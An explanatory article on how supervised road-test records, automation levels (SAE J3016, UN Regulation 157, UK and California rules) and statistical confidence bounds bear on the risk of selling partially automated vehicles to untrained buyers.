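# Using supervised road tests to judge the risk of selling partially automated vehicles

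## What a supervised test can and cannot tell a seller

In a partially automated vehicle, software does some or all of the driving for part of a trip, while a person in the driver's seat keeps some responsibility for the rest. Manufacturers develop these vehicles on public roads with a test driver trained to supervise the vehicle and take over when something goes wrong. After enough testing, manufacturers sell them to people without that training. Some buyers must supervise the system all the time, others may look away until it alerts them to take over, and with the most automated features nobody has to do anything. The seller, and any authority that has to permit the sale, needs to know how well the test results predict the risk once buyers are in the driver's seat.

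### The basic terms

Engineers and regulators take most of their vocabulary for driving automation from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers in the car, lorry and aerospace industries.

The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the surroundings. For a driver following a lorry on a motorway, it includes staying in lane, holding the gap, noticing the lorry's brake lights, braking, deciding to overtake and signalling, but not choosing the destination or the route.

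The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed a feature. SAE International gives the example of a motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. Over a short stretch of faded paint, the feature can use its digital map and the position of the vehicle ahead instead, but a human has to drive if the lines stay hidden for longer.

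The system then issues a *takeover request*, which tells the human to resume driving. (The standard's term is "request to intervene".) A feature for motorway traffic jams might issue one on reaching a crash scene, so that the person can steer around it. The system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates motorway traffic passing roadworks and gives the driver, for example, ten seconds to respond. If the driver does not, the simulated car brakes to a standstill, for example at 3 metres per second squared. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 280 metres in those ten seconds and another 130 while braking. The ten seconds is an input to the simulation and was not measured on real drivers.

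A *minimal risk condition* is a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. For example, a driverless vehicle in a city centre reaches one when it responds to an internal fault by turning on its hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and summoning help. SAE International uses a different term, *failure mitigation strategy*, for the last-resort stop that some cars make in their lane after the human has ignored a takeover request.

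A *disengagement* occurs when automated driving ends and control passes to the human. Sometimes the system initiates it, as when a radar sensor fails and the system requests a takeover. In a *deliberate disengagement*, the human chooses to take control. For example, if a test driver brakes after seeing a cyclist wobble near the kerb, nobody can observe what the software would have done about the cyclist.

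With these terms the six levels of driving automation fit in a short table.

| Level | Name | What the system does while engaged | What the person in the driver's seat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or helps for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises constantly, corrects at once |
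| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Performs the whole dynamic driving task within its operational design domain | May look away, but must respond to a takeover request or an obvious vehicle failure |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does the same, and reaches a minimal risk condition by itself | Nothing |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does what a Level 4 system does, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

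Automation levels apply to individual features, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 feature that parks it. The manufacturer assigns each level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The scheme has critics, but regulators use it, and it at least makes clear what the driver and the feature are each supposed to do.

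### Three people in the same seat

The test driver is there to catch errors. The *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained its new rules for automated vehicles, says a test driver has to watch what is happening around the vehicle, how its steering and brakes respond, and how the automated system reacts to its surroundings, and has to be able to take over immediately. A January draft of the rules, the DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), adds that the driver sits in the driver's seat and holds the right class of licence.

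A buyer who must supervise the system has a Level 2 feature. In theory, this buyer has nearly the same job as the test driver, which is to watch the road, supervise the system and immediately take over the whole driving task when necessary. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an undated plain-language guide to the standard, says that "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

Test drivers and buyers supervise the system in different circumstances. A test driver is paid to expect errors from unfinished software, and has an employer who can limit the length of a shift and review the recordings. The buyer has paid for a feature that makes driving less work, uses it on the way home after a long day, and may have gone months without seeing it make a serious mistake. The buyer is probably less attentive as a result. SAE International lists over-reliance due to complacency among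 the reasons for monitoring the user, and considers such monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3.

A buyer with a Level 3 or Level 4 feature may look away from the road. At Level 3 the buyer must still stay receptive, which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. The buyer should notice a takeover request or the pull of a burst tyre in the same way. At Level 4 the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. The car may still prompt the passenger to drive, for instance when the motorway ends. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, the passenger then has to drive to reach the destination, whereas a Level 3 buyer has to drive to stay safe.

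The standard assigns each person a role, which the person keeps even while neglecting it. A Level 3 buyer who has fallen asleep is still, by the standard's definition, the user who is supposed to be ready to take over. A feature's level therefore defines what the human should do, but how often real buyers do it has to be measured.

### Whose safety record is it?

Under the standard, a feature that the manufacturer intends as Level 4 counts as Level 4 during testing, even if a test driver supervises every kilometre. The classification is therefore based on the intended product, but the collision record comes from a vehicle with a professional supervisor inside.

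A clean test record therefore reflects how the vehicle and its test driver performed together. It is good evidence that the manufacturer can go on testing in the same way on the same roads without causing much harm. But it does not directly measure the risk of selling the vehicle, which will then operate with a different human or with none.

An invented fleet shows how large the gap can be. The *example fleet* has driven 2 million km under supervision, on one software version, without a collision. The manufacturer compares the vehicle with the collision rate of human driving, the *human benchmark*, which is 1 collision per million km in this example. At that rate, human drivers would have had about two collisions over the same distance.

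That sounds reassuring. But the zero is the joint product of two unknown quantities. The *unsupervised collision rate* is the number of collisions per million km that would occur if nobody ever took over. The *miss probability* is the chance that the human fails to prevent a collision that a timely takeover would have prevented. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a timely takeover could have prevented every one of these collisions and that takeovers cause none of their own. Then:

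collision rate with a human in the seat = unsupervised collision rate × that human's miss probability

If the test drivers have a miss probability of 1 in 100 (all figures from here on are made up), either of two vehicles could have produced the example fleet's record. The better vehicle has an unsupervised collision rate of 0.1 per million km, a tenth of the human benchmark, and a 99.8% chance of completing 2 million supervised km without a collision. The worse vehicle has a rate of 10 per million km, ten times the benchmark. Its test drivers can expect to face about 20 impending collisions and miss 0.2 of them on average, so its chance of a clean record is still about 82%.

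A supervised test with no collisions hardly distinguishes a vehicle ten times safer than the human benchmark from one ten times more dangerous. If the manufacturer sells the more dangerous vehicle to buyers who fail to prevent 1 in 5 potential collisions, they will have 2 collisions per million km, double the benchmark. If it sells the same vehicle for unsupervised use, they will have 10.

The two vehicles would differ in their disengagements. Test drivers would have prevented about 20 collisions in the worse vehicle and most likely none in the better one. But the disengagements would also include many more takeovers that prevented nothing, because a careful test driver takes over before knowing whether a collision would occur. The California DMV has dropped its general disengagement reports for this reason. Manufacturers had to report every deactivation, including precautionary and routine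 ones, and the department concluded that the reports offered no meaningful insight into safety. It now asks for the cases in which a test driver takes over in response to a system failure. A skilled and cautious test driver lowers the number of collisions and raises the number of disengagements, so a seller who takes either number at face value will misjudge the vehicle.

Level 3 test results can also mislead because of *silent failures*, which are dangerous errors that the system gives no warning of. Suppose the software fails to detect a stalled car in its lane and so issues no takeover request. The test driver is watching the road and brakes, but a buyer who is answering email, as the feature permits, has no warning to respond to. For such errors, the buyer's miss probability could be close to 1, however quickly the same person reacts to a takeover request.

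Changing the driver also breaks an assumption behind the statistics. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the usual way of calculating a failure rate from distance driven assumes an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. New software or different roads can alter the rate, which is why the example fleet stays on one software version. The sale itself changes the conditions, because a buyer replaces the test driver, even if the software and roads stay the same.

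### Who does what, and in which order

According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver (another name for the test driver) and then without a driver before it can apply for commercial deployment. For light vehicles, each phase must cover 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km). The manufacturer also prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The department decides whether to grant the permits.

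The driverless phase produces a record of how the vehicle performs without a test driver, which is what a seller needs for a Level 4 product. It doesn't show whether a buyer would take over safely after a Level 3 takeover request. These rules don't cover Level 2 features, though authorities elsewhere do rule on them, as the Dutch authority did when it approved Tesla's system.

A full assessment has nine steps. The manufacturer does most of the work and the approval authority judges it. An independent assessor, who has no stake in the sale, can check the work for either of them.

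1. The manufacturer classifies the feature by what it asks of the human and defines the operational design domain. The authority checks that the design and the owner's instructions fit the classification.
2. The manufacturer proposes a risk target, usually relative to a human benchmark, and calculates how much driving it would take to show that the vehicle meets it. The authority accepts the target or sets a stricter one.
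3. The manufacturer runs the supervised tests and records them in enough detail for others to reconstruct what happened.
4. Its analysts sort the disengagements by cause and seriousness. This takes judgement, so an assessor should sort a sample again without seeing the first answers.
5. For the serious cases the analysts run a *counterfactual simulation*, a replay of the recorded disengagement that estimates what would have happened had nobody taken over. From the results they estimate the unsupervised collision rate.
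6. Researchers, at the manufacturer or outside it, measure how ordinary buyers respond. They use *staged takeovers*, failures or handovers that they provoke on purpose, and these should include silent failures. The outcome is an estimate of the buyers' miss probability.
7. The manufacturer combines the two estimates in the way that the level requires. At Level 4 the miss probability drops out, because nobody is there to take over. The assessor repeats the calculation.
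8. The authority decides whether the evidence supports the sale, and under what conditions. Where the law requires no approval in advance, the manufacturer makes this decision alone.
9. After the sale the manufacturer collects data on collisions and failures from the vehicles in use, and the authority restricts or withdraws the feature if the estimates turn out to have been too favourable.

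## Classifying the system by what it asks of the human

An assessor starts by working out what the feature will ask of its buyer, since this decides which tests count as evidence. The marketing name is little help, and even the level leaves out useful detail. It is better to ask four questions:

1. Who has to notice that something is wrong?
2. How much time does the human get to respond?
3. What happens if the human does nothing?
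4. May the human look away from the road?

The classification should come from the design documents and the owner's instructions. Observing people in the car can mislead, because a nervous passenger may watch the road even if the car needs no supervision, and a careless driver may read messages even if it does.

### The human's job at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Under J3016, a Level 2 driver's duties include supervising the system, taking over from it, and deciding when to switch it on and off. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes these duties from the standard's 2018 edition.

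At Level 2 the human has to notice the problem, and the standard guarantees no time to respond. Suppose the software follows an old road marking towards a barrier 60 metres ahead. At 100 km/h the driver has about two seconds to see the error, understand it and steer. If the driver does nothing, the car hits the barrier unless a separate safety system, such as automatic emergency braking, prevents it. So the driver can't look away for longer than a glance at the mirrors.

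At Level 3 the system monitors the road and its own condition, and must detect when it needs the human to take over. The human becomes the *fallback*, the person who drives on or brings the car to a safe stop after a failure or at the edge of the operational design domain. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* uses J3016's term for this person, the *fallback-ready user*. The user may look away, but has to notice evident failures as well as takeover requests, which leave at least several seconds to respond. Level 3 is weakest on the third question, because J3016 doesn't require the system to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so the car may not stop safely if the user doesn't respond to a request.

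At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback, so if the human does nothing, the trip should at worst end early.

The first question therefore separates Level 2 from Level 3, and the third separates Level 3 from Level 4. Knowing where the driver's hands are does not answer either question.

### How a Level 3 handover works under UN Regulation 157

An authority that has to approve a car needs a more exact figure than "several seconds". The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives exact times for automated lane keeping, a feature engineers usually class as Level 3. The feature may drive at up to 130 km/h (60 km/h in the original text), on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While it is active, it performs the whole dynamic driving task.

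The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand", and the reason for the demand determines when the system must issue it. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as the exit on its route, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For roadworks, bad weather, a load that has fallen off a lorry, or a failure that leaves the system unable to meet the regulation, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

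| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Warns the driver, stops any film or game on its built-in screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*: switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop |
| Standstill | Switches the feature off, and keeps it off until the next time the driver starts the car |

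The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared during this stop. A car that can change lanes by itself may head for the hard shoulder, while others stop in their own lane. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds and another 160 while braking, so it has to request a takeover more than half a kilometre before a planned exit. Gentler braking would lengthen this distance.

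The car must normally wait at least those ten seconds before it begins to stop, but a hazard can arrive sooner. If a collision is imminent and braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would not prevent it, the system must make an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. After a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. The regulation allows for the system then being unable to meet its other requirements, but the system must still aim for a safe handover. This is one reason such a car needs a capable human in it, even though it can stop itself.

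The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is still available. The car must request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also monitor signs of readiness, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of them have confirmed readiness within the last 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car must give a distinctive warning, and request a takeover if the warning has gone on for 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep just after passing the check could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the takeover request, and for at least ten more before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 2 km in that time. The system is still driving throughout, so this is tolerable as long as it makes no mistake.

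All these times start when the system detects something. They help a driver who is slow to respond to a warning, but not when the system fails silently and gives no warning. Protection against silent failures has to come from the regulation's more general rules, which require the manufacturer to show that the system recognises every situation in which it has to hand over, and that it causes no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

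An assessor should also check that the regulation still applies to the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) records a proposal to exempt lane-keeping features already approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems.

### Other ways of grading automation

Numbered levels of automation are much older than automated cars. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale in 1978 in a report on controlling undersea vehicles remotely. At the first level, the human does everything. At the fifth, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves, while at the sixth it acts unless the human stops it in time. At the tenth, the computer decides what to do and whether to tell the human.

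The scale works well for separate decisions. If a car proposes to overtake and waits for the driver to confirm, it is at the fifth level, and if it announces the manoeuvre and leaves time to cancel, it is at the sixth. But a car adjusts its steering many times per second, and nobody can approve each adjustment. The scale also doesn't specify who should notice when the computer has misread the road, because it grades only how much authority the computer has.

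Some Level 2 features require the driver to hold the wheel and others don't, but all of them require the driver to watch the road. The popular shorthand of "hands off" at Level 2, "eyes off" at Level 3 and "mind off" at Level 4 is roughly right about Level 3 but misleading about Level 2. A buyer who learns that "hands off" is allowed may well conclude that the car doesn't need supervision.

Specialists also simplify the levels. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues (2023), in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, describe Level 3 in terms of hands and eyes, and then write that a Level 4 vehicle can drive unsupervised "under all conditions". That would make the operational design domain unlimited, which under J3016 happens only at Level 5. (Their entry on Level 4 also mentions "proper settings", which is nearer the mark.)

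Mobileye, which supplies carmakers with cameras and driving software, proposed a simpler version in 2023. It classifies a system by whether the driver's eyes must be on the road, whether the driver's hands must be on the wheel, whether the vehicle needs a driver at all, and whether the vehicle must be able to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. The four categories are eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off, and no driver. A buyer can understand them without studying a standard, and they separate two kinds of Level 2 feature that J3016 treats alike. They also match Mobileye's product range. They don't state how long the driver has to respond, so an assessor would still need the second of the four questions.

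The UK classifies by legal responsibility instead. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat becomes a *user-in-charge* while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. The user-in-charge usually cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, for instance if it breaks the speed limit, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request and keeps other duties, such as insuring the car. A vehicle can also be authorised to travel without a user-in-charge, in which case a licensed operator is responsible for the journey. A person who has to supervise the car constantly is still the driver. The Act has no numbered levels, but the human's role is close to Level 2 for a driver who supervises, Level 3 for a user-in-charge, and Level 4 when there is no user-in-charge.

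Under J3016, whether a feature qualifies depends only on whether the manufacturer intended the vehicle to travel autonomously. The Act also requires the vehicle to be capable of doing so safely and legally.

### A level records an intention

Canellas and Haga quote the standard's statement that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". A Level 4 label therefore doesn't give a collision rate or a failure rate, or mean that the software is finished. The example fleet's clean record could have come from a better or a worse vehicle, and both would be Level 4 if the manufacturer designed them to drive without human help.

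This is sensible for a prototype. Engineers can't remove the test driver until they have evidence that the vehicle is safe, and it would be odd if the vehicle's classification jumped from Level 2 to Level 4 when the driver got out. Similarly, under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, having a person monitor the vehicle and stand ready to drive doesn't affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle.

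Classifying a system this way causes problems when a company declares the lower level. Two cars could have identical software, each with a human who watches the road and corrects mistakes. If the first manufacturer says it is developing a Level 4 feature, it needs a testing permit and test drivers in California. If the second says its product is driver assistance, which makes it Level 2, it may sell the car to anyone with a driving licence. The second car's buyers then do much the same work as the first car's test drivers, but without their training.

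Tesla, the best-known case, sells its Full Self-Driving software as a feature that the driver must supervise, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised for years that the software will drive unsupervised. In late 2020 Tesla's lawyers told the California DMV that the company expected the finished city-streets version to stay at Level 2. In Tesla's favour, J3016 classifies the feature a buyer actually gets, and Tesla instructs buyers to supervise this one. A later version could be a different feature with a different level. Critics reply that a company which collects driving data from its customers' cars in order to remove the human is testing a Level 4 system, even if its manual requires the driver to supervise.

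J3016 can't resolve this, because the answer depends on whether one considers the manufacturer's intention for today's release or for the whole project. If the manufacturer makes the final decision about what its intention is, it can also choose which rules apply to it.

California has tried to close this gap. Its old definition of an autonomous vehicle excluded driver-assistance systems that could not drive without a human's control or monitoring, so a manufacturer could stay outside the rules by pointing to the current limits of its product. The new rules, finalised on 28 April 2026 according to the technology-law blog Inside Global Tech, cover a vehicle that is "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the department may use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle has such a feature. That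 wording was already in the draft California DMV (2025) put out for comment. In the final version, the department added the manufacturer's own demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media sources as examples, so that companies would know what to expect.

If a manufacturer releases a video of its car crossing a city with nobody touching the controls, the department may now use the video as evidence of the company's design goal. This seems fair, since the company chose to release it. Videos and news reports are better evidence of what a company is aiming for than of what its car can do, because a demonstration can show the best of many attempts on a chosen route, and a news report may repeat an executive's boast. That may be enough here, since the department is only deciding whether the vehicle needs a permit. The phrase "with the goal" could still cause disputes when a company says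 that its goal lies in a future version. The rules allow the department to look beyond the manufacturer's label, but they don't require it to reclassify any particular car.

### Is Level 2 a job that people can do?

The dispute so far assumes that a correct label would be a good thing. Canellas and Haga, who come from research on aviation and military automation, argue that the levels lead to bad design and Level 2 is the worst case. They begin with Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a motorway barrier in California. Tesla responded that the crash could only have happened because Huang was not watching the road, despite several warnings. Canellas and Haga think engineers should have expected such inattention.

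They argue that designers automate whatever the technology allows and leave the rest to the human, without asking whether the rest makes a coherent job. At Level 2, the human's job is mostly monitoring, and research going back to 1951 has found that people can't keep that up for long periods. (The section on measuring how buyers respond covers the driving experiments.) They also argue that a driver with little to do loses track of the situation, comes to accept what the automation does, and over time gets less practice at driving. When something goes wrong, that driver suddenly has to do everything.

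The duty to decide when the system should be on makes this worse. To decide well, the driver would have to know what the software depends on, such as a clear lane line or a correct reading of the car ahead, and most of this is hidden. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to someone whose only teammate has all the instructions. The teammate may stop without notice, and that person must then finish the work and take the blame if it fails.

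A court can hold a designer liable for an accident if scientists already knew of a systematic link between the accident and a precaution the designer failed to take. Canellas and Haga believe nearly 70 years of research establish this link, so a manufacturer can't defend itself merely by showing that the driver looked away.

SAE International defends J3016 as only a taxonomy. In the edition that Canellas and Haga cite, the standard "is not a specification and imposes no requirements", and exists so that people can communicate clearly. This defence has some merit, since a carmaker that gives drivers a poor monitoring task would give them the same one if Level 2 had a different name, and nothing in the standard stops it from adding a camera that checks where the driver is looking. Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 scale, also said in 2018 that he never meant levels of automation as a prescription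 for design. But he then cited the American road-safety regulator's levels for cars as an example of levels that don't suit their context.

J3016 itself imposes no requirements, but this is a weaker defence once regulators adopt its levels. In California's rules, a vehicle's level helps decide whether its maker needs a permit, so the levels impose requirements there through the law.

The claim about human ability is harder to dismiss, but Canellas and Haga refer to six fatal crashes, five involving Teslas and one an Uber, and give no distance driven. Their article therefore can't show how often supervision fails or whether these cars crash more than others. The research they cite gives good reason to expect buyers to have a higher miss probability than J3016's description of an attentive driver would suggest, though it doesn't imply that every driver misses every error. How much higher has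 to be measured for each design, because it will depend on features such as how the car checks attention.

Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, make a different objection, which is that a level stays fixed while the driver and the road keep changing. They propose scores between 0 and 1 that the car would update as it drives. The *driver involvement deficit* is the share of the driver's capacity that is missing, and the *vehicle engagement deficit* is the share of full automation that the car lacks. For a road of given difficulty, they define:

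cumulative deficit = vehicle engagement deficit + driver involvement deficit − 1

A negative result means that driver and car together have capacity to spare, and a positive one means that they have too little. For example, if a car has a vehicle engagement deficit of 0.3 and its alert driver has a deficit of 0.1, the result is −0.6 (the numbers are made up). If the driver becomes drowsy and their deficit rises to 0.8, the result is +0.1 and the car should prepare to stop, even though its SAE level hasn't changed.

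This describes the problem of the tired buyer better than a level can. However, nobody can yet calculate the sum reliably. Halin and colleagues note that the scores can only be estimated, and that it is still unclear how to combine them into a measure of risk. Adding the two deficits also assumes that driver and car cooperate perfectly, which they don't do in a bad takeover. For now, an assessor can use the level to establish who is responsible for what, but has to estimate the risk from tests.

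### Three features to classify

The following features are invented. It is worth trying the four questions on each of them before looking at the table.

Feature A steers and controls speed on motorways, and the driver may let go of the wheel. A camera tracks the driver's eyes. The car beeps if the driver looks away for more than a few seconds, and slows to a stop if the driver ignores the beeping. According to the manual, the driver must watch the road at all times.

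Feature B drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver may watch a film on the built-in screen. When the jam clears, the car requests a takeover. If the driver does not respond, the car waits ten seconds and then stops in its lane.

Feature C is a prototype shuttle on a fixed route in a city centre. A test driver sits with both hands close to the wheel all day. The manufacturer has designed the shuttle to pull over by itself after any failure and plans to run it without staff on board next year.

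| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice the problem? | The driver | The system, apart from evident failures such as a burst tyre | The system |
| How much time does the human get? | None guaranteed | At least ten seconds in a normal handover | Needs no human response |
| What if the human does nothing? | The error continues | The car stops in its lane | The shuttle pulls over |
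| May the human look away? | No | Yes, but must stay available | Yes, once testing is over |
| J3016 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Mobileye's categories | Eyes-on/hands-off | Eyes-off/hands-off | No driver |
| Role under the UK Act, if authorised where necessary | Driver | User-in-charge | Driver during the test, no user-in-charge afterwards |

Feature A is the easiest to overrate as Level 3 or even Level 4, because the driver's hands are free and the car can stop by itself. It is below Level 3 because the driver must still catch its mistakes. The car stops when it detects an inattentive driver, but if it misreads a lane marking while the driver is watching, it may never detect the mistake.

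Feature B is Level 3 because the manufacturer still relies on a person to take over. It can look like Level 4 because the car stops when nobody responds, but that stop, in a live lane, is a last resort. A buyer who mistakes the feature for Level 4 may go to sleep while using it.

Under J3016, Feature C is Level 4 from the first day of testing, although it looks like Level 2 to anyone watching the test driver. UK law still treats the test driver as the vehicle's driver, because under the Act a vehicle isn't travelling autonomously while somebody monitors it in order to intervene immediately. If the manufacturer sold the same software in a family car and told buyers to supervise it constantly, that product would be Level 2, and the assessor would need to find out how well those buyers supervise.

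## Setting the risk target and the distance needed to show it

Once the assessor knows what a feature requires of its buyer, the manufacturer has to say how safe the feature should be. It could aim for a vehicle that is safer than the average driver, one that is as safe as a careful and competent driver, or one that poses no unreasonable risk. The target determines how far the test fleet has to drive, and some targets require more driving than a fleet can realistically do.

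### Safer than whom?

The average driver is the easiest target to measure, because governments publish how far people drive and how often they crash. The example fleet uses this target, with a human benchmark of 1 collision per million km. But the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or reading a message, and they crash more often than other drivers. A vehicle could therefore crash less often than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most sober drivers.

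The UK has a stricter target. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer overall. Nobody keeps collision statistics for careful and competent drivers, so engineers tend to apply this target to one situation at a time. Suppose a car pulls in 20 metres ahead of the automated vehicle, travelling 30 km/h slower. A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared gets about 13 metres closer before the speeds match, and so avoids a collision. An automated vehicle that hits the car fails. If the gap were only 10 metres, the careful driver would hit the car too, and the assessor would excuse the automated vehicle. The result depends heavily on the reaction time assumed for the driver, since one who took two seconds to react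 would hit the car even with a 20-metre gap.

The broadest target is the absence of unreasonable risk. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) define safety this way in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, following the car industry's standards. This target covers risks that an average can hide. For example, a vehicle might have half as many collisions as human drivers but often fail to recognise people in wheelchairs, which few people would call reasonable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, want testers to estimate an overall crash rate partly to guard against such "singular and unreasonable risks", but that rate would reveal the wheelchair problem only if testers also broke it down by who was hit.

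"Unreasonable" also has to become a number before anyone can test for it. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misjudges its surroundings, lists several principles for choosing one:

- *As low as reasonably practicable*: the manufacturer keeps reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- *Minimal endogenous mortality*: the new technology must not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group that is least likely to die.
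- *Positive risk balance*: the system must prevent more harm than it causes.
- *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (French for "overall at least as good"): the system must match comparable systems already in use.

According to Betschinske and colleagues, all of these need a benchmark, so an assessor who starts from "no unreasonable risk" still has to compare rates. The average driver probably works best as a minimum, with the stricter targets applied to the situations and people whose risk an average can hide.

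### What moves the human benchmark

The human crash rate depends on which driving and which crashes are included. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a human rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles, based on Michigan data for 2016 to 2021. That is about 1.9 per million km, nearly twice the example fleet's benchmark.

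Road type can change the figure a great deal. Suppose human drivers have 0.5 collisions per million km on motorways and 2 in towns (these figures and those in the next paragraph are made up). If they do two thirds of their driving on motorways, their overall rate is 1. A test fleet that does 90% of its driving on motorways should have a benchmark of 0.65. If its manufacturer uses 1 anyway, the vehicle can have 50% more collisions than humans on the same roads and still appear to match them.

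The risk target also depends on which drivers are included in the comparison. If drunk and drowsy people drive 5% of the distance but have 30% of the collisions, everyone else's collision rate is 0.74 times the average. Vehicle age has a similar effect, because the average includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, while someone shopping for an automated car would otherwise buy a new conventional one. Comparing the automated car with cars of all ages therefore credits the automation with ordinary improvements in braking and crash protection.

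The definition of a crash can bias the comparison in either direction. A test vehicle's sensors record every contact, including a mirror clipped at walking pace, whereas a driver who scrapes a bollard seldom tells the police. If the manufacturer counts every contact but takes the figure for human drivers from police reports, its vehicle will look worse than it is. Deaths are less likely to go unreported, but they depend on seat belts and airbags as well as driving.

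Liu and colleagues' comparison mixes road types. They tested Autoware.Universe, open-source Level 4 software, in a simulated town with a 30 mph limit, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The human rate appears to cover all of Michigan, including motorways, so the factor for town driving is probably smaller. The mismatch hardly matters when the factor is 1,000, but it could determine whether a vehicle within 50% of the benchmark appears to meet it.

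### What a clean record proves

With a target and a benchmark, the assessor can calculate how much a clean record proves. If a vehicle has an average of r collisions per km, and its collisions occur independently of one another, then

chance of no collision in d km = e^(−r × d)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the assessor sets this chance to 5% and solves for r:

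95% upper limit = −ln(0.05) / d ≈ 3 / d

For the example fleet, 3 divided by 2 million km gives 1.5 collisions per million km. A vehicle with a higher rate would complete the test without a collision less than 5% of the time. But a rate between 1 and 1.5 is still plausible, so the fleet has not shown that it meets the benchmark of 1. It needs a total of about 3 million km without a collision to show that.

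The 5% is a convention. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 doesn't specify a confidence level and uses 67% in its worked example. The example fleet has already passed by that standard.

| Confidence | Upper limit after 2 million clean km | Clean distance needed for a benchmark of 1 per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.55 per million km | 1.1 million km |
| 95% | 1.5 per million km | 3.0 million km |
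| 99% | 2.3 per million km | 4.6 million km |

The authority should therefore fix both the confidence level and the distance before it sees the results. Suppose the vehicle's real rate is exactly 1 collision per million km, which gives it a 5% chance of passing a 3-million-km test. It has one collision, and the manufacturer asks to continue to 4.7 million km, the distance at which a test planned to allow one collision would give 95% confidence. If the authority always grants this request, the vehicle's overall chance of passing rises to 7.6%, and a second extension on the same terms raises it to 9.4%. Betschinske and colleagues rule out extensions for this reason. After a failed test, the manufacturer has to start again from zero, first modifying the vehicle if the failure was serious enough.

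*Sequential tests* allow the analyst to check the results continuously. They help most when a few collisions are likely, since the test doesn't have to restart after each one. They seldom shorten a test with no collisions. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the usual sequential test can be shorter than the fixed distance only if it has more than about a 92% chance of failing a vehicle that should pass.

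The fixed test also often fails vehicles that are safer than the benchmark. A vehicle with half the benchmark collision rate has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million km without a collision, and one with a tenth of the benchmark rate will fail about a quarter of the time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle is worse than a human.

The limit applies to the vehicle together with its test driver. With the earlier miss probability of 1 in 100, a combined rate of up to 1.5 collisions per million km allows an unsupervised rate of up to 150 per million km. Driving 3 million km without a collision would lower this upper limit only to 100. On this evidence alone, the fleet would need 300 million collision-free km to lower it to the human benchmark. The later steps of the assessment therefore concentrate on the disengagements.

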